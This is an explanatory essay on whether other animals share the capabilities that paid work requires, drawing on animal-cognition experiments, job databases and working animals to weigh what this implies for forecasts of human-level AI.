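# Do animals already have the capabilities that economic work requires, and what does that imply about the gap to human-level AI?

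## What is the claim, and why does it matter for AI forecasts?

Much of what people do for pay rests on abilities that other animals also have, such as seeing, moving around, remembering places and learning from results. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use this overlap to judge how far machines are from matching people, but they disagree about what it implies. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel talked with Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. When Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on what sets humans apart, Sutton asked why anyone would want to set them apart. If we understood a squirrel, he said, we would be "almost all the way there to understanding human intelligence", and language is "just a small veneer on the surface".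 Patel thought the differences obviously mattered. In his view, no animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors, so people who want to reproduce intelligence should look for whatever makes those things possible.

Patel gave Henrich's example of seal hunting in the Arctic. Nobody could reason out all the steps, from making the bait to preparing meat that won't poison anyone, so each generation has to copy its elders and perhaps adjust a little. Sutton agreed, but still called this copying a small thing on top of trial-and-error learning and learning to predict, which people share with other animals.

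Sutton was talking about how to understand intelligence, and he made no claim about which jobs a squirrel-like machine could do. A month later, in *Andrej Karpathy*, an interview with a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Tesla, Patel remembered the remark as "most of the way to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI that equals people in all areas). That is a stronger claim than Sutton's. Biologists can understand an organ that no engineer can build, and a machine equal to a squirrel might not be able to do any work that an employer wanted. But Patel's looser version is the one that matters for forecasts, because forecasters want to know when machines will be able to do people's work.

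### Capabilities, work and human-level AI

A capability is something that a person, an animal or a machine can reliably do, such as keeping track of an object that has gone out of sight. Tasks and jobs combine many capabilities. The difference matters when people try to measure AI. For example, the project described in the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* first asked experts how well AI would do on 13 occupational tasks. In September 2022, it asked experts about the particular capabilities that each of those tasks required, hoping to free the ratings from the details of one workplace. Jobs are broader still, and Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* treats the move from narrow tasks to messier, open-ended jobs as a separate question.

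Economic work is any activity that someone would pay for, whether physical, social or intellectual. Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* observes that most of the effects people expect from AI, from new science to cyberattacks, involve work that people already do for money. It also points out that people may still prefer a human therapist to an equally skilled machine, so a machine's ability to do a job doesn't determine whether it will get the job.

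Human-level AI here means AI that can do nearly all economic work about as well as people can. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with Manyika, the computer scientist Yann LeCun instead uses the term for systems with all the capabilities of humans, which he says is what people really mean by AGI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a write-up of a forecasting tournament, uses a definition that depends on price, under which "cheap AI systems are fully substitutable for human labor". A robot that cleaned rooms perfectly but cost ten times a cleaner's wage would have the capabilities but would not meet that definition.

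Most of the current dispute concerns large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers train them to predict the next word in a vast body of human text, then train them further by rewarding answers that people rate highly or that pass a computer's checks, such as a working program. In ordinary use the network's internal settings stay fixed, although a model can learn things within a single conversation or working session.

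### The argument in four steps

Nobody in the exchange between Sutton and Patel laid the argument out formally. In the form that matters for work it runs as follows.

1. Economic work draws on many capabilities, including perception, movement, memory, learning and social understanding as well as language and abstract reasoning.
2. Other animals have most of these capabilities.
3. Animals nevertheless do very little of the work.
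4. So a narrow remainder, the capabilities that only humans have or that other animals have in a far weaker form, accounts for the difference.

There is evidence for the second step. The psychologist Lucy Cheke, writing with Marta Halina and Matt Crosby in OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, gives the example of a cat that sees a mouse run into a tunnel. The cat may wait at the entrance, go round to the other end, dig, or reach in with a paw. These actions make sense only if the cat understands that the mouse still exists when it is out of sight. Psychologists call this understanding object permanence, and people rely on it all day at work without noticing.

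The phrase "other animals have" is less clear. A list that takes navigation from one species, tool use from another and cooperation from a third doesn't describe any real animal. Shevlin (2019) and co-authors define general intelligence as the ability to use the same core set of mental resources on a wide range of tasks, and by that standard it matters a good deal whether a single animal has all the capabilities. The same problem comes up with machines, since one program may predict the shapes of proteins and another may drive a car. The word "most" also depends on how finely someone divides the list, since vision could be one entry or thirty.

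The move from the third step to the fourth is weaker still. Animals might be missing from the workforce because their bodies are unsuited to the work, they have no interest in an employer's aims, or they cost too much to train and feed. If these reasons explain part of their absence, the human-specific capabilities explain less of it, and a machine would gain less from acquiring those capabilities than the argument suggests.

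### Two opposite forecasts

All four steps are about animals. A forecast about machines also needs an assumption about which capabilities are harder to build, and versions of the argument differ on that assumption.

On one view, the capabilities unique to humans are the hardest to reproduce, because many species can see, walk and find their way home but only humans write proofs. An LLM that writes, programs and does mathematics would then have the hardest capabilities already, and the rest should be easier. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes a common version of this view, in which a superintelligence, meaning an AI well beyond human ability, would work out how to make robots that perform as well as people.

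Or suppose that the capabilities we share with animals are the hard part. Then language and mathematics were the easy part, and a machine that excels at them may still be a long way from doing most work. LeCun has argued this for years. In a February 2023 post, reproduced in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024), he wrote that cat-level and dog-level AI would have to come before human-level AI and that nobody was near either. He later pointed out that a cat's 800 million or so neurons, with some 2,000 connections each, have 1.6 trillion connections in total, about as many as the largest LLMs of the time had adjustable parameters. He asked why those LLMs weren't as smart as a cat, and concluded that something big was missing.

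The arithmetic behind the cat comparison is less certain than the conclusion. Language Log pointed out that a living connection between neurons is much more complicated than a single number in a network, and that "smart" covers many abilities, some of which cats lack, such as summarising the news. One reader noted that much of a cat's brain is used for tasks like coordinating its walk, which an LLM doesn't have to do. That would make the comparison even less favourable to the LLM. LeCun's newer statements don't rely on the neuron count. In Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* he says that scaling up LLMs will not lead to human-level AI, and in the conversation with Manyika he says that current systems don't come close to animals in understanding the physical world or in planning.

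If Sutton is right that matching a squirrel is most of the problem of building human-level AI, then a machine that matched one would be nearly at human level, and forecasts for it should be short. The same belief implies a long forecast for LLMs, which on his account have barely started because they don't learn from the consequences of their own actions.

| Starting point | If human-specific capabilities are the hard part | If shared capabilities are the hard part |
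|---|---|---|
| A machine good at language and mathematics | Close to human level | Far from human level |
| A machine that perceives, moves and learns like an animal | Far from human level | Close to human level |

People who say that only a narrow gap remains may therefore contradict each other about what is difficult. Some think that LLMs already have the rare and difficult part. Others think that humans have only a small addition to what animals have, so the milestone to watch for is a machine reaching animal level. AI Impacts' *Promising research projects* (2018) lists the comparison with chimpanzees as a reason to expect sudden progress near human level. That comparison belongs with the second view, though *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that it rests on a sample of one.

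Patel himself noticed that today's AI fits poorly into a ranking that puts animals below people. He told Sutton that all mammals seem capable of continual learning, which is learning during use, without a separate training phase and without losing old skills. AI systems lacked this ability, yet they could solve hard mathematical problems that almost no animal could attempt. The lack of continual learning matters for work in particular. Sutton explained that people become useful in a job because they encounter the particular clients and habits of their own small part of the world, and nobody could have taught them all of that in advance.

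A capability that every mammal has and LLMs lack is evidence of a gap, but it gives little support to the long forecast because it reveals little about how long the gap will take to close. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel suggested that developers might add continual learning to LLMs fairly simply, for instance by letting a model decide when to retrain itself on what it has just seen. He was agnostic about whether this would work, and said that the most naive version, retraining on everything the model observes, reportedly works poorly.

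Some of the capabilities that AI still lacks may also be ones that animals lack. The UK government's AI Security Institute says that AI systems perform at expert level in certain fields where answers are easy to check, including mathematics. It also says that AI needs further advances "on all fronts" before it can reliably automate most cognitive labour, and one of those fronts is work whose quality is hard to verify. Animals don't do that kind of work, which includes judging whether a legal strategy or a business plan is good. An LLM could be strong in some human-specific capabilities and weak in others, which neither column of the table allows for.

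Karpathy doubts that we can learn much from the comparison. He told Patel that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, which it can't have learned by trial and error; evolution built the ability in. LLM developers instead train networks to imitate what people have put on the internet, and he says the result is more like ghosts than animals. If he is right, there is no reason to expect machines to gain capabilities in the same order as animals did, and "cat level" may not be a stage they pass through. This didn't lead Karpathy to a short forecast. In October 2025 he guessed that AI agents that could work like an employee or an intern were about a decade away, and he called the guess an intuition from some fifteen years of watching other people's predictions.

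### Number, value and difficulty

Much of the confusion comes from treating three quantities as one: how many of the capabilities needed for work are also found in animals, how much economic value depends on the capabilities animals lack, and how hard each capability is to engineer. The job of cleaning hotel rooms shows how these quantities differ.

Most of the capabilities the cleaner's job requires look like ones animals have. The cleaner finds the way along a corridor, spots what is out of place, grips a wet glass without dropping it, steps round a suitcase and remembers which rooms are done. *"Low-Level" Cognitive Skills*, a set of slides by Cheke, Halina and Crosby, breaks a similar chore into where to put the cup, how to get there and what to do about obstacles. The human-specific capabilities are fewer, and include reading the list of rooms, understanding the card on the door handle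 and guessing which papers on the desk are rubbish.

Value doesn't divide up in the same proportions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the job needs ten capabilities, eight of them shared with animals, and that the hotel pays only for a finished room. Let each capability *x* equal 1 if the worker has it and 0 if not, and let *p* be the price of a clean room. Then the value of the work is

*V* = *p* × *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*₁₀

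An ape with only the eight shared capabilities would produce no economic value, because the two human-specific factors are zero, and a language model with only those two would also produce none. All of the value depends on having both sets, so we can't assign a percentage of it to each. In real jobs, though, some capabilities are usually useful without the rest. For example, software could plan a cleaner's round while a person makes the beds.

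Wages are also a poor guide to how hard a job is to automate. Cheke et al. write that adults differ very little in these basic skills. An employer can find them in almost any applicant and has little reason to pay extra for them, however much the work depends on them. The cleaner's pay, for example, reflects how many people could do the job. Automation can also change what a skill is worth. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that wages may rise in some occupations that AI affects, while others may employ more people because the work now needs less expertise.

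The order changes again when tasks are ranked by how hard they are to automate. No other animal can read the room list, but an LLM can do it routinely. Stripping a bed in a cluttered room, where the sheets fall differently each time, takes sight and touch that many animals have in some form, yet this may well be harder to build into a machine. When Patel remarked on how strange it is which things turn out to be hard and which easy, Sutton replied by naming Moravec's paradox, the observation that formal reasoning has been easier to build into machines than the perception and movement of a small child. The roboticist Hans Moravec, and later Ege Erdil in Epoch AI's *Moravec's paradox*, proposed evolutionary explanations.

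A forecaster who counts capabilities can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* expects most of the future economic gains from AI to come from tasks it can't yet perform, so a few missing capabilities may prevent much of that gain. Inference Magazine reports that many growth models give growth of 20 percent a year or more once machines can do every task, a result that depends on the last few tasks as much as on the first. In the hotel example, a machine with nine of the ten capabilities still can't finish a room. The tenth could take one software update or twenty years to add, depending on which capability it is.

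## Which capabilities does work require, and which of them do animals have?

The hotel example used an invented list of ten capabilities. Real lists give different impressions of how much of what work requires is also found in other animals, mostly because their makers designed them for different purposes.

### Three lists of what work requires

Labour economists often start from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of more than 900 occupations. It divides what a worker needs into abilities (lasting attributes of a person), skills (capacities that people develop) and knowledge (organised facts and principles), as Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026) explain in *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?*. For each occupation, O\*NET scores every ability, skill and area of knowledge from 1 to 5 for importance and from 0 to 7 for how much of it the job demands.

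O\*NET's 52 abilities are the part of it that overlaps most with animal research. They come from the work of the psychologist Edwin Fleishman. According to I/O Solutions' *Fleishman's Taxonomy of Human Abilities* (2017), he collected the abilities earlier researchers had identified, refined them until they were useful for describing tasks, and had other psychologists comment on the merged list. In O\*NET's version, 21 abilities are cognitive and the other 31 cover movement, strength, stamina and the senses, including seven for vision and four for strength.

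Eight trained analysts score each occupation. Burgoyne and Reeder (2025), in *O\*NET Analyst Ratings of Occupational Abilities*, say that analysts probably understand the definitions better than workers do, and that some workers may inflate their scores to influence pay. The analysts agree almost perfectly, but for most occupations they can see the average scores from an earlier round, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

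The analysts' scores can miss abilities that work requires. One example is spatial orientation, which means knowing where you are and where other things are in relation to you. If at least six of the eight analysts give an ability the lowest importance score, the database marks it as not relevant to that occupation. In the round that Burgoyne and Reeder describe, this happened to spatial orientation in 35 of 78 occupations, even though someone who lacked it couldn't find their way to work. These low scores make sense because people use the database to tell occupations apart, and an ability that every applicant has doesn't help with that.

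Other basic capabilities, such as object permanence, have no entry. The OECD similarly says that many skill lists overlook basic skills, which testers rarely assess in adults. *The O\*NET content model*, a review of the database, also finds significant gaps and duplication in its content, and often vague wording.

In their 2021 chapter, Cheke and colleagues list basic skills that job databases miss, which they call common sense. They drew on research with animals and young children and kept the skills that matter for AI in the workplace. Nine entries concern places, objects and causes, and eleven concern other people. The list is the most useful one for comparing people with animals, but it is also the easiest to misuse, because psychologists who study animals look for capabilities that animals might plausibly have. A list drawn from their work will therefore contain many shared capabilities,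 whether or not animals have most of the capabilities that work requires. The list also has no separate entries for planning, self-control or tool use, and it leaves out strength and touch.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) draws on research on the human mind to divide thinking into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions, which include planning and holding back impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The list describes what a system can do, not how it does it, which makes it easier to apply to a bird or a computer program.

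This list barely covers physical abilities. Burnell and colleagues give motor control one sentence and don't discuss touch, smell or the sense of temperature in detail, although they say all three could be very useful for cooking or manufacturing. The OECD, by contrast, includes manipulation among the nine human abilities in its AI indicators. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some tasks that most people can do. They add that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance in practical work.

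### Finding the way

A warehouse picker who has walked down four aisles and turned twice can usually point back to the packing bench. Cheke and colleagues call this path integration, navigating by one's own movements without relying on landmarks. Desert ants do it very well. In *The Ant Odometer*, Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006) trained ants to walk ten metres along a straight channel from their nest to some food, then caught them at the food and changed the length of their legs. On the way home, ants on stilts made of pig bristle walked about 15 metres before they started searching for the nest. Ants with shortened legs started searching after less than six metres. Both groups had apparently taken about as many steps as on the way out. Few researchers dispute that animals can do this. It doesn't require much understanding of space, because a running total of steps and turns is enough.

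If a pallet blocks the usual aisle, the picker also needs a cognitive map, an internal picture of how places and routes fit together. Researchers have disputed the evidence for cognitive maps in animals since the 1940s, when the psychologist Edward Tolman and his colleagues blocked a route that their rats knew and offered 18 new ones. The largest share of the rats, 36 percent, chose a route that pointed almost straight at the food. But a lamp hung near the food, so the rats may simply have headed for the light. Bennett (1996), in *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps?*, argued that no study had yet ruled out simpler explanations, such as path integration or recognising a familiar landmark from a new angle.

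The best later evidence for cognitive maps comes from wild Egyptian fruit bats. *Cognitive Map-Based Navigation in Wild Bats* (Toledo et al., 2020) tracked 172 of them over 3,449 bat-nights. The bats seldom searched at random. They made long, straight flights to particular trees and often took shortcuts. The team used simulations and releases from unfamiliar starting points to test whether simpler strategies could explain this behavior. The paper claims only that the results are consistent with a map, but they are considerably stronger evidence than Tolman had.

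### Objects and what can be done with them

A cat that waits for a mouse at the mouth of a tunnel saw the mouse go in. An animal has to infer where an object is if it didn't see the object move, which psychologists call an invisible displacement. For example, someone hides a ball in a box, carries the box behind a screen, leaves the ball there and then shows the animal the empty box. A home carer makes the same kind of inference when a hearing aid was last seen in the bedclothes and the bedclothes are now in the washing machine.

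Object permanence is a single entry on most lists of capabilities, but dogs have only part of it. *Do Dogs Understand Invisible Displacement?* (Collier-Baker, Davis and Suddendorf, 2004) found that dogs could locate a toy moved inside a container only when the container was left next to the toy's hiding place. Two chimpanzees later passed a test with similar controls for this cue. In a 2014 review, Kelly Jaakkola concluded that only great apes had shown convincing evidence of the harder capability, tracking objects that move while hidden.

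An affordance is what an object or space allows someone to do with it. Warehouse pickers judge affordances when they decide how to grip an awkward parcel, and carers do so when they judge whether a wheelchair will fit through a door. Bumblebees can judge the width of a gap relative to their own bodies. Ravi and colleagues (2020) filmed about 400 flights through openings of different widths and found that bees turned sideways to pass through gaps narrower than their wingspan. The bees may need only a simple rule linking vision to wing movements to do this.

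Choosing an object for a purpose is closer to what workers do. In *Selection of Effective Stone Tools by Wild Bearded Capuchin Monkeys*, Visalberghi and colleagues (2009) offered eight monkeys artificial stones for cracking nuts, including some large stones that were lighter than small ones. The monkeys lifted and tapped the stones and tended to choose the heavier ones, which crack nuts better. Similarly, a warehouse picker may test the weight of a box before lifting it.

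### What, where and when

A carer who opens a client's fridge has to remember what is in it, which shelf each thing is on and how long it has been there. Clayton and Dickinson (1998), in *Episodic-Like Memory During Cache Recovery by Scrub Jays*, tested almost the same ability in scrub jays, which hide food and come back for it later. The jays hid peanuts and wax-moth larvae, which they prefer to peanuts, in trays of sand. Birds that had learned that larvae go bad looked for larvae first after 4 hours, but for peanuts first after 124 hours. Birds that had never found rotten larvae kept looking for larvae. The experimenters had removed all the food before the test, so the jays couldn't have found it by smell.

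Nobody has overturned this result, but researchers disagree about what kind of memory it involves. A jay could succeed by sensing how faded a memory is, without knowing when the event happened. Roberts and colleagues (2008) found that rats in a comparable task relied on how long ago an event had happened, not on when it happened. This kind of memory may also be uncommon. Hampton, Hampstead and Murray (2005) found that rhesus monkeys remembered what food was hidden and where, but did not take into account when it was hidden.

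The term "episodic-like" allows for these doubts. Cheke and colleagues reserve "episodic memory" for remembering a whole event and mentally reconstructing the experience. The jay's kind of memory would be enough for remembering the food in the fridge. But a carer also has to notice that a client has told the same story three times since Monday, which Cheke and colleagues point out can be an early sign of memory decline. No animal experiment comes close to showing this ability.

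### Causes and tools

Someone who sees a barometer fall expects a storm, unless they know they pushed the needle down themselves. *Causal Reasoning in Rats* (Blaisdell et al., 2006) tested whether rats make the same distinction. The rats first learned that a light came before a tone and also before food, so hearing the tone suggested that the light had come on and food was due. Later, some rats heard the tone by itself, and others produced it by pressing a lever. The rats that produced the tone looked for food less often, as they should if they understood that their lever press, and not the light, had caused it.

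Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009) repeated the procedure and concluded that competition between two actions could instead account for the difference. A rat that is busy with a lever has less time to put its nose in the food tray.

The evidence from New Caledonian crows is more varied. Jelbert and colleagues (2014) gave them tubes of water with food floating out of reach, which the crows could raise by dropping objects in. The crows preferred tubes of water to tubes of sand, sinking objects to floating ones, solid objects to hollow ones, and high water levels to low ones. They failed when they had to consider the width of the tube, and when stones dropped in one tube raised the water in another through a hidden U-shaped connection. Ghirlanda and Lind (2017) pooled the results of many such experiments with birds and argued that the birds improved mostly by trial and error as the food came closer.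 A carer who used trial and error to learn whether a cup will stay on a sloping chair arm would spill some tea in the process.

*Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* (Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik, 2002) describes a crow called Betty who bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. She succeeded in nine of ten valid trials. Nobody had trained her to do it, and crows don't encounter wire in the forest. But she may have been applying a habit typical of her species to a new material, since *Tool Bending in New Caledonian Crows* (Rutz and colleagues, 2016) reports that wild-caught crows of the same species bend plant stems when they make tools. Plenty of skilled manual work also consists of applying a familiar technique to a new material, but the later finding makes Betty's hooks weaker evidence than they first seemed that she had worked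 out what a hook was for.

### Planning and self-control

Planning means choosing actions now for the sake of a later goal, as when a carer buys a week's food for a client who can't go out. In *Ravens Parallel Great Apes in Flexible Planning for Tool-Use and Bartering* (2017), Kabadayi and Osvath taught five ravens to open a box of food with a stone. They then took the box away and offered the birds a tray holding the stone and several useless objects. The ravens usually chose the stone, kept it and used it when the box came back, even after a 17-hour wait.

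Critics have proposed associative learning instead, learning that one thing tends to go with another or that an action tends to bring a reward. The stone had already brought the ravens food, so it might have become attractive in itself, and they could then have picked it up without imagining a future use for it. Lind (2018), in *What Can Associative Learning Do for Planning?*, simulated a simple learner with no representation of the future, and it reproduced the ravens' choices.

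Boeckle and colleagues (2020) designed an experiment to address this objection. They showed New Caledonian crows one of several devices, offered them five objects five minutes later and gave them the device ten minutes after that. Each device needed a different tool, so a crow that simply preferred one tool would often have chosen wrong. The crows chose the right tool for the device they had seen and ignored tools that had been useful before. This is probably the best evidence of planning in birds, although the crows only had to plan ten minutes ahead.

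Experiments on food storing provide weaker evidence that animals plan. Earlier studies had reported that jays store food where they expect to need it. Amodio and colleagues (2021), including Nicola Clayton, a pioneer of this research, tested Eurasian jays with a design that could distinguish planning from a simpler learned habit. The birds spread their food roughly evenly, which neither explanation predicts.

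Workers also need self-control, for example to leave a cash drawer alone or stay calm with a shouting client. Schnell and colleagues (2021) found that six cuttlefish ignored food they could have right away and waited 50 to 130 seconds for food they preferred.

MacLean and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolution of Self-Control*, compared 567 animals from 36 species. In one test, food was placed in a clear tube with open ends, and the animal had to reach it through an end without first bumping into the front. Great apes did very well. But van Horik and colleagues (2018) found that pheasants did better on such tests if they had earlier experience with transparent barriers, and that more persistent birds did worse. A low score may therefore reflect only a lack of experience with transparent materials.

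### Reading others and learning from them

Cheke and colleagues give an office example of inferring other people's intentions. A worker should process papers that a colleague has placed on the desk, but put back papers that have fallen there from a shelf. The two piles may look identical and differ only in whether the colleague meant to leave them there.

Psychologists split this ability into levels. Behaviour reading means predicting what someone will do from their expression, actions and situation. A minimal theory of mind adds an idea of their goal, and a full theory of mind adds what they know, want and believe.

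In *Chimpanzees Know What Conspecifics Do and Do Not See*, Hare and colleagues (2000) let a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee compete for two pieces of food. The subordinate could see both pieces, but a barrier hid one of them from the dominant animal. Subordinates preferred the hidden piece. When Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002) tried to replicate the finding, subordinates showed no preference in which piece they approached first. Bräuer, Call and Tomasello (2007) later replicated the original result and suggested that it depended on how far apart the pieces were.

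Even the successful version has a simpler explanation. A chimpanzee might have learned that rivals go for food they are facing, without any idea that they see it. A carer can do a lot by reading behaviour in this way, such as noticing that someone is about to fall. But reading behaviour is not enough to work out why a client who took her tablets yesterday is refusing them today.

New workers learn much of a job by watching, which can involve several kinds of learning. A learner can copy the movements, which is imitation, or copy the result but find another way to get it, which is emulation. Cheke and colleagues describe an adult with an armful of books who turns on a light with an elbow. A child who then uses a hand is emulating. Observational conditioning is simpler, and they illustrate it with rhesus monkeys that had no fear of snakes until they saw other monkeys react with fear.

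Whiten, Horner and de Waal (2005), in *Conformity to Cultural Norms of Tool Use in Chimpanzees*, taught one chimpanzee in each of two groups a different way of getting food out of the same device. Most of the others in each group learned their group's method, while none of the chimpanzees in a third group, which had no trained member, worked out how to get the food. So chimpanzees learn useful techniques from one another. It is harder to tell how much of this is copying movements and how much is learning what the device does. Whether chimpanzees can build up skills over generations, like the seal hunting in Henrich's example, is a separate question.

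### No single animal in these experiments has the whole set

The animals so far include an ant, a bee, a bat, a jay, a raven and a chimpanzee. No real animal has all the abilities found across these species. The ant can't make tools, for example, and nobody has shown that the cuttlefish learns a trade by watching others. The failures, such as those of the dogs and rhesus monkeys, are also specific to the species.

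Of all animals, great apes come closest to having all the capabilities. Besides following hidden objects and learning from each other, they save tools for later. Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes Save Tools for Future Use*, found that bonobos and orangutans did this up to 14 hours ahead. Martin-Ordas and colleagues (2010) found that apes chose frozen juice over a less-liked food after five minutes but not after an hour, when the juice would have melted. This is similar to how the jays gave up on old larvae. Someone who claims that animals have most of the capabilities can therefore point to apes alone, without combining evidence from ants and crows.

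Even so, these tests were done on different apes in different laboratories, often in very small numbers and after long training. Nobody has tested one chimpanzee on the whole list, let alone on combining the capabilities. The care worker combines them all the time. For example, an aide helping someone out of a bath has to hold them steady, watch their face, remember that their left knee is bad and avoid slipping.

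### A care worker's visit, entry by entry

The *Home Health Aides* entry in the job database O\*NET OnLine lists tasks with importance scores out of 100. Keeping records of the patient's condition scores highest (87), followed by helping patients in and out of beds, baths and wheelchairs (85) and bathing them (82). Reading to or talking with them scores 77, and checking pulse, temperature and breathing scores 73.

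Judging by its tasks, this job is about as physical as it is verbal, but the ability scores in the same entry make it look mainly verbal. Speaking gets 72 and understanding speech 69, while manual dexterity gets 47, keeping one's balance 35 and spatial orientation 19. The scores give this impression because almost every applicant can already find their way around and keep their balance.

The table lists what one visit requires and marks each requirement as shared with other animals, partly shared or human-specific. "Partly shared" means either that animals have the capability in a weaker form or that the evidence is disputed.

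| What the aide does | Capability | Marking |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the way round the client's home | Navigation | Shared |
| Walks, bends and keeps balance | Control of the body | Shared |
| Looks under the bed for a dropped hearing aid | Object permanence | Shared |
| Sees that the client is unsteady or upset | Behaviour reading | Shared |
| Judges whether a walking frame will fit past the bed | Affordances | Partly shared |
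| Remembers which food in the fridge is old | Memory for what, where and when | Partly shared |
| Puts a cup where it won't slide off | Causal inference | Partly shared |
| Opens a tin and changes a dressing | Tool use | Partly shared |
| Buys food for the week | Planning | Partly shared |
| Stays patient with an angry client | Self-control | Partly shared |
| Works out why the client is refusing a tablet | Theory of mind | Partly shared |
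| Learns to use a hoist by watching a nurse | Social learning | Partly shared |
| Talks with the client and the family | Spoken language | Human-specific |
| Follows a prescription and writes up the visit | Reading and writing | Human-specific |

These markings are judgements, and another reader could reasonably change several. Object permanence is marked "shared" because the hearing aid has only dropped out of sight. If it had gone into the wash with the sheets, "partly shared" would be a better mark. Changing a dressing takes finer finger control than any of the tool experiments tested, so a strict reader might mark it "human-specific".

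By these markings, animals fully have four of the 14 capabilities, partly have eight and lack two. This seems to support the claim that animals have most of what work requires, but only if the partial ones count. If the sceptics are right that animals lack causal inference, planning and theory of mind, the number they lack rises from two to five, about a third of the list.

The count also depends on how the list is divided, even though the aide's work stays the same. O\*NET has separate entries for speaking, understanding speech, writing and reading. Dividing language that way makes 4 of 16 entries human-specific, or 25 percent instead of 14. Also combining navigation, body control, object permanence, affordances, memory for places and causal inference into one entry called physical common sense raises the figure to 4 of 11, or 36 percent.

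The only human-specific capabilities a warehouse picker needs might be reading a label and following a few instructions. According to Cheke and colleagues (2021), finding one package also requires seeing it as an object, judging how to handle its shape and weight, and realising that the barcode may be on the side facing away. When they wrote, Amazon's robots carried whole racks along fixed paths, while people still did the picking and packing. They also thought that a robot carer without these basic skills would work only in a home where the floor was always clear. By their account, the robots of 2021 could read a barcode once it was in view, and mainly lacked capabilities from the upper half of the table.

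## What work do animals actually do, and why is it so little?

Animals do very little economic work today, but they did much more in 1900, when horses still ploughed fields, pulled carts and canal boats, and worked underground in coal mines. According to the economic historian Gregory Clark, England's working horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about three million by 1960.

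Horses in 1924 could do everything that horses in 1901 could, but engines had become a cheaper alternative. Clark points out that there was always a wage at which all the horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed. Unlike a tractor, which uses fuel only while it runs, a horse has to be fed even on days it doesn't work.

The tractor had none of the horse's perception. A horse could see a ditch, and a milkman's horse often learned the delivery route and walked to the next house by itself. Farmers bought tractors anyway, because the person who had steered the horse could steer the tractor. So a machine can take an animal's job without most of the animal's capabilities, as long as a person supplies the missing ones.

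### Noses and human partners

Many of the animals that still have jobs are used for their senses. In *Pigeons in a Pelican* (1960), the psychologist B. F. Skinner wrote that people have always used animals' senses because they are either sharper than ours or more convenient.

The charity APOPO takes about nine months to train an African giant pouched rat to smell explosives. The rats are too light to set off a landmine, and they ignore the scrap metal that slows down people with metal detectors. APOPO says a rat can search an area the size of a tennis court in 30 minutes, while a person with a detector may need up to four days. Its best-known rat, Magawa, found more than 100 mines and other explosives in Cambodia over about five years.

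APOPO also trains rats to smell tuberculosis in sputum, the mucus that patients cough up. The charity says a rat can check 100 samples in 20 minutes, which would take a laboratory technician up to four days. These figures don't measure accuracy. The rats mostly recheck samples that clinics have already judged negative, and laboratory staff must then confirm any the rats pick out.

In both jobs, people do almost everything except the smelling. In a minefield, they mark out the lanes, lead the rat on a line, note where it scratches and dig up the mine.

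Sheepdogs do more of the job themselves. A good dog can bring a flock down a hillside on a few whistled commands, partly because breeders have kept the wolf's stalking and chasing and bred out most of the killing. In a 2014 study, Arnott and colleagues surveyed owners of Australian herding dogs. They put the median cost of a dog over its working life at 7,763 Australian dollars and the median value of its work at 40,000. Owners may overrate their dogs, but even at half that value, the work would be worth more than twice what the dog cost.

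Dogs' sensitivity to people makes them easy to direct but may also make them less reliable. In a 2011 experiment, Lisa Lit and colleagues led 18 handlers of drug- or explosives-detection dogs to expect hidden scents in the rooms they searched. There were none, but the handlers reported at least one alert in 123 of 144 searches. Some dogs may have responded to cues from their handlers, and some handlers may have seen alerts that never happened. The experiment couldn't fully separate these explanations.

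### Pigeons as inspectors

During the Second World War, Skinner trained pigeons to guide bombs by pecking at an image of the target. According to MIT Technology Review, he believed that animals could learn a complicated job if a trainer broke it into simple parts and gave them enough time and food. The military never used the birds in combat.

Bob Bailey, the first director of training for the US Navy's dolphin program, told Smithsonian Magazine, "We never found an animal we could not train." If he is right, stubbornness or stupidity isn't the main reason animals do so little work. But Bailey was talking about the behaviors he had tried to teach, and people don't hire trainers to teach animals jobs like bookkeeping.

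Thom Verhave, a student of Skinner's who worked for a drug company, came close to using pigeons as factory inspectors in the 1960s. The company made about 20 million gelatin capsules a day, according to *Animal Guidance Systems*, and sorting out the defective ones was slow and expensive. Verhave's pigeons watched capsules pass a window on a moving belt and pecked a key to report defects, with food as the reward. The anthropologist E. O. Smith writes in *Cotton in the Bottle* that the birds learned the task within a week and made errors less than 1 percent of the time. When two birds worked together, they made almost none.

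About 10 percent of the capsules on the belt were defective, so a bird that passed every capsule would have been wrong 10 percent of the time. The pigeons did far better, but even a 1 percent error rate on the company's whole output would mean 200,000 mistakes a day.

By Smith's account, the project ended over publicity rather than accuracy. Middle managers were delighted with the prototype, but the owners feared a public relations disaster if word got out that pigeons were checking the medicine. The pigeons had the capabilities this task required, so the owners' decision isn't evidence of any capability that animals lack.

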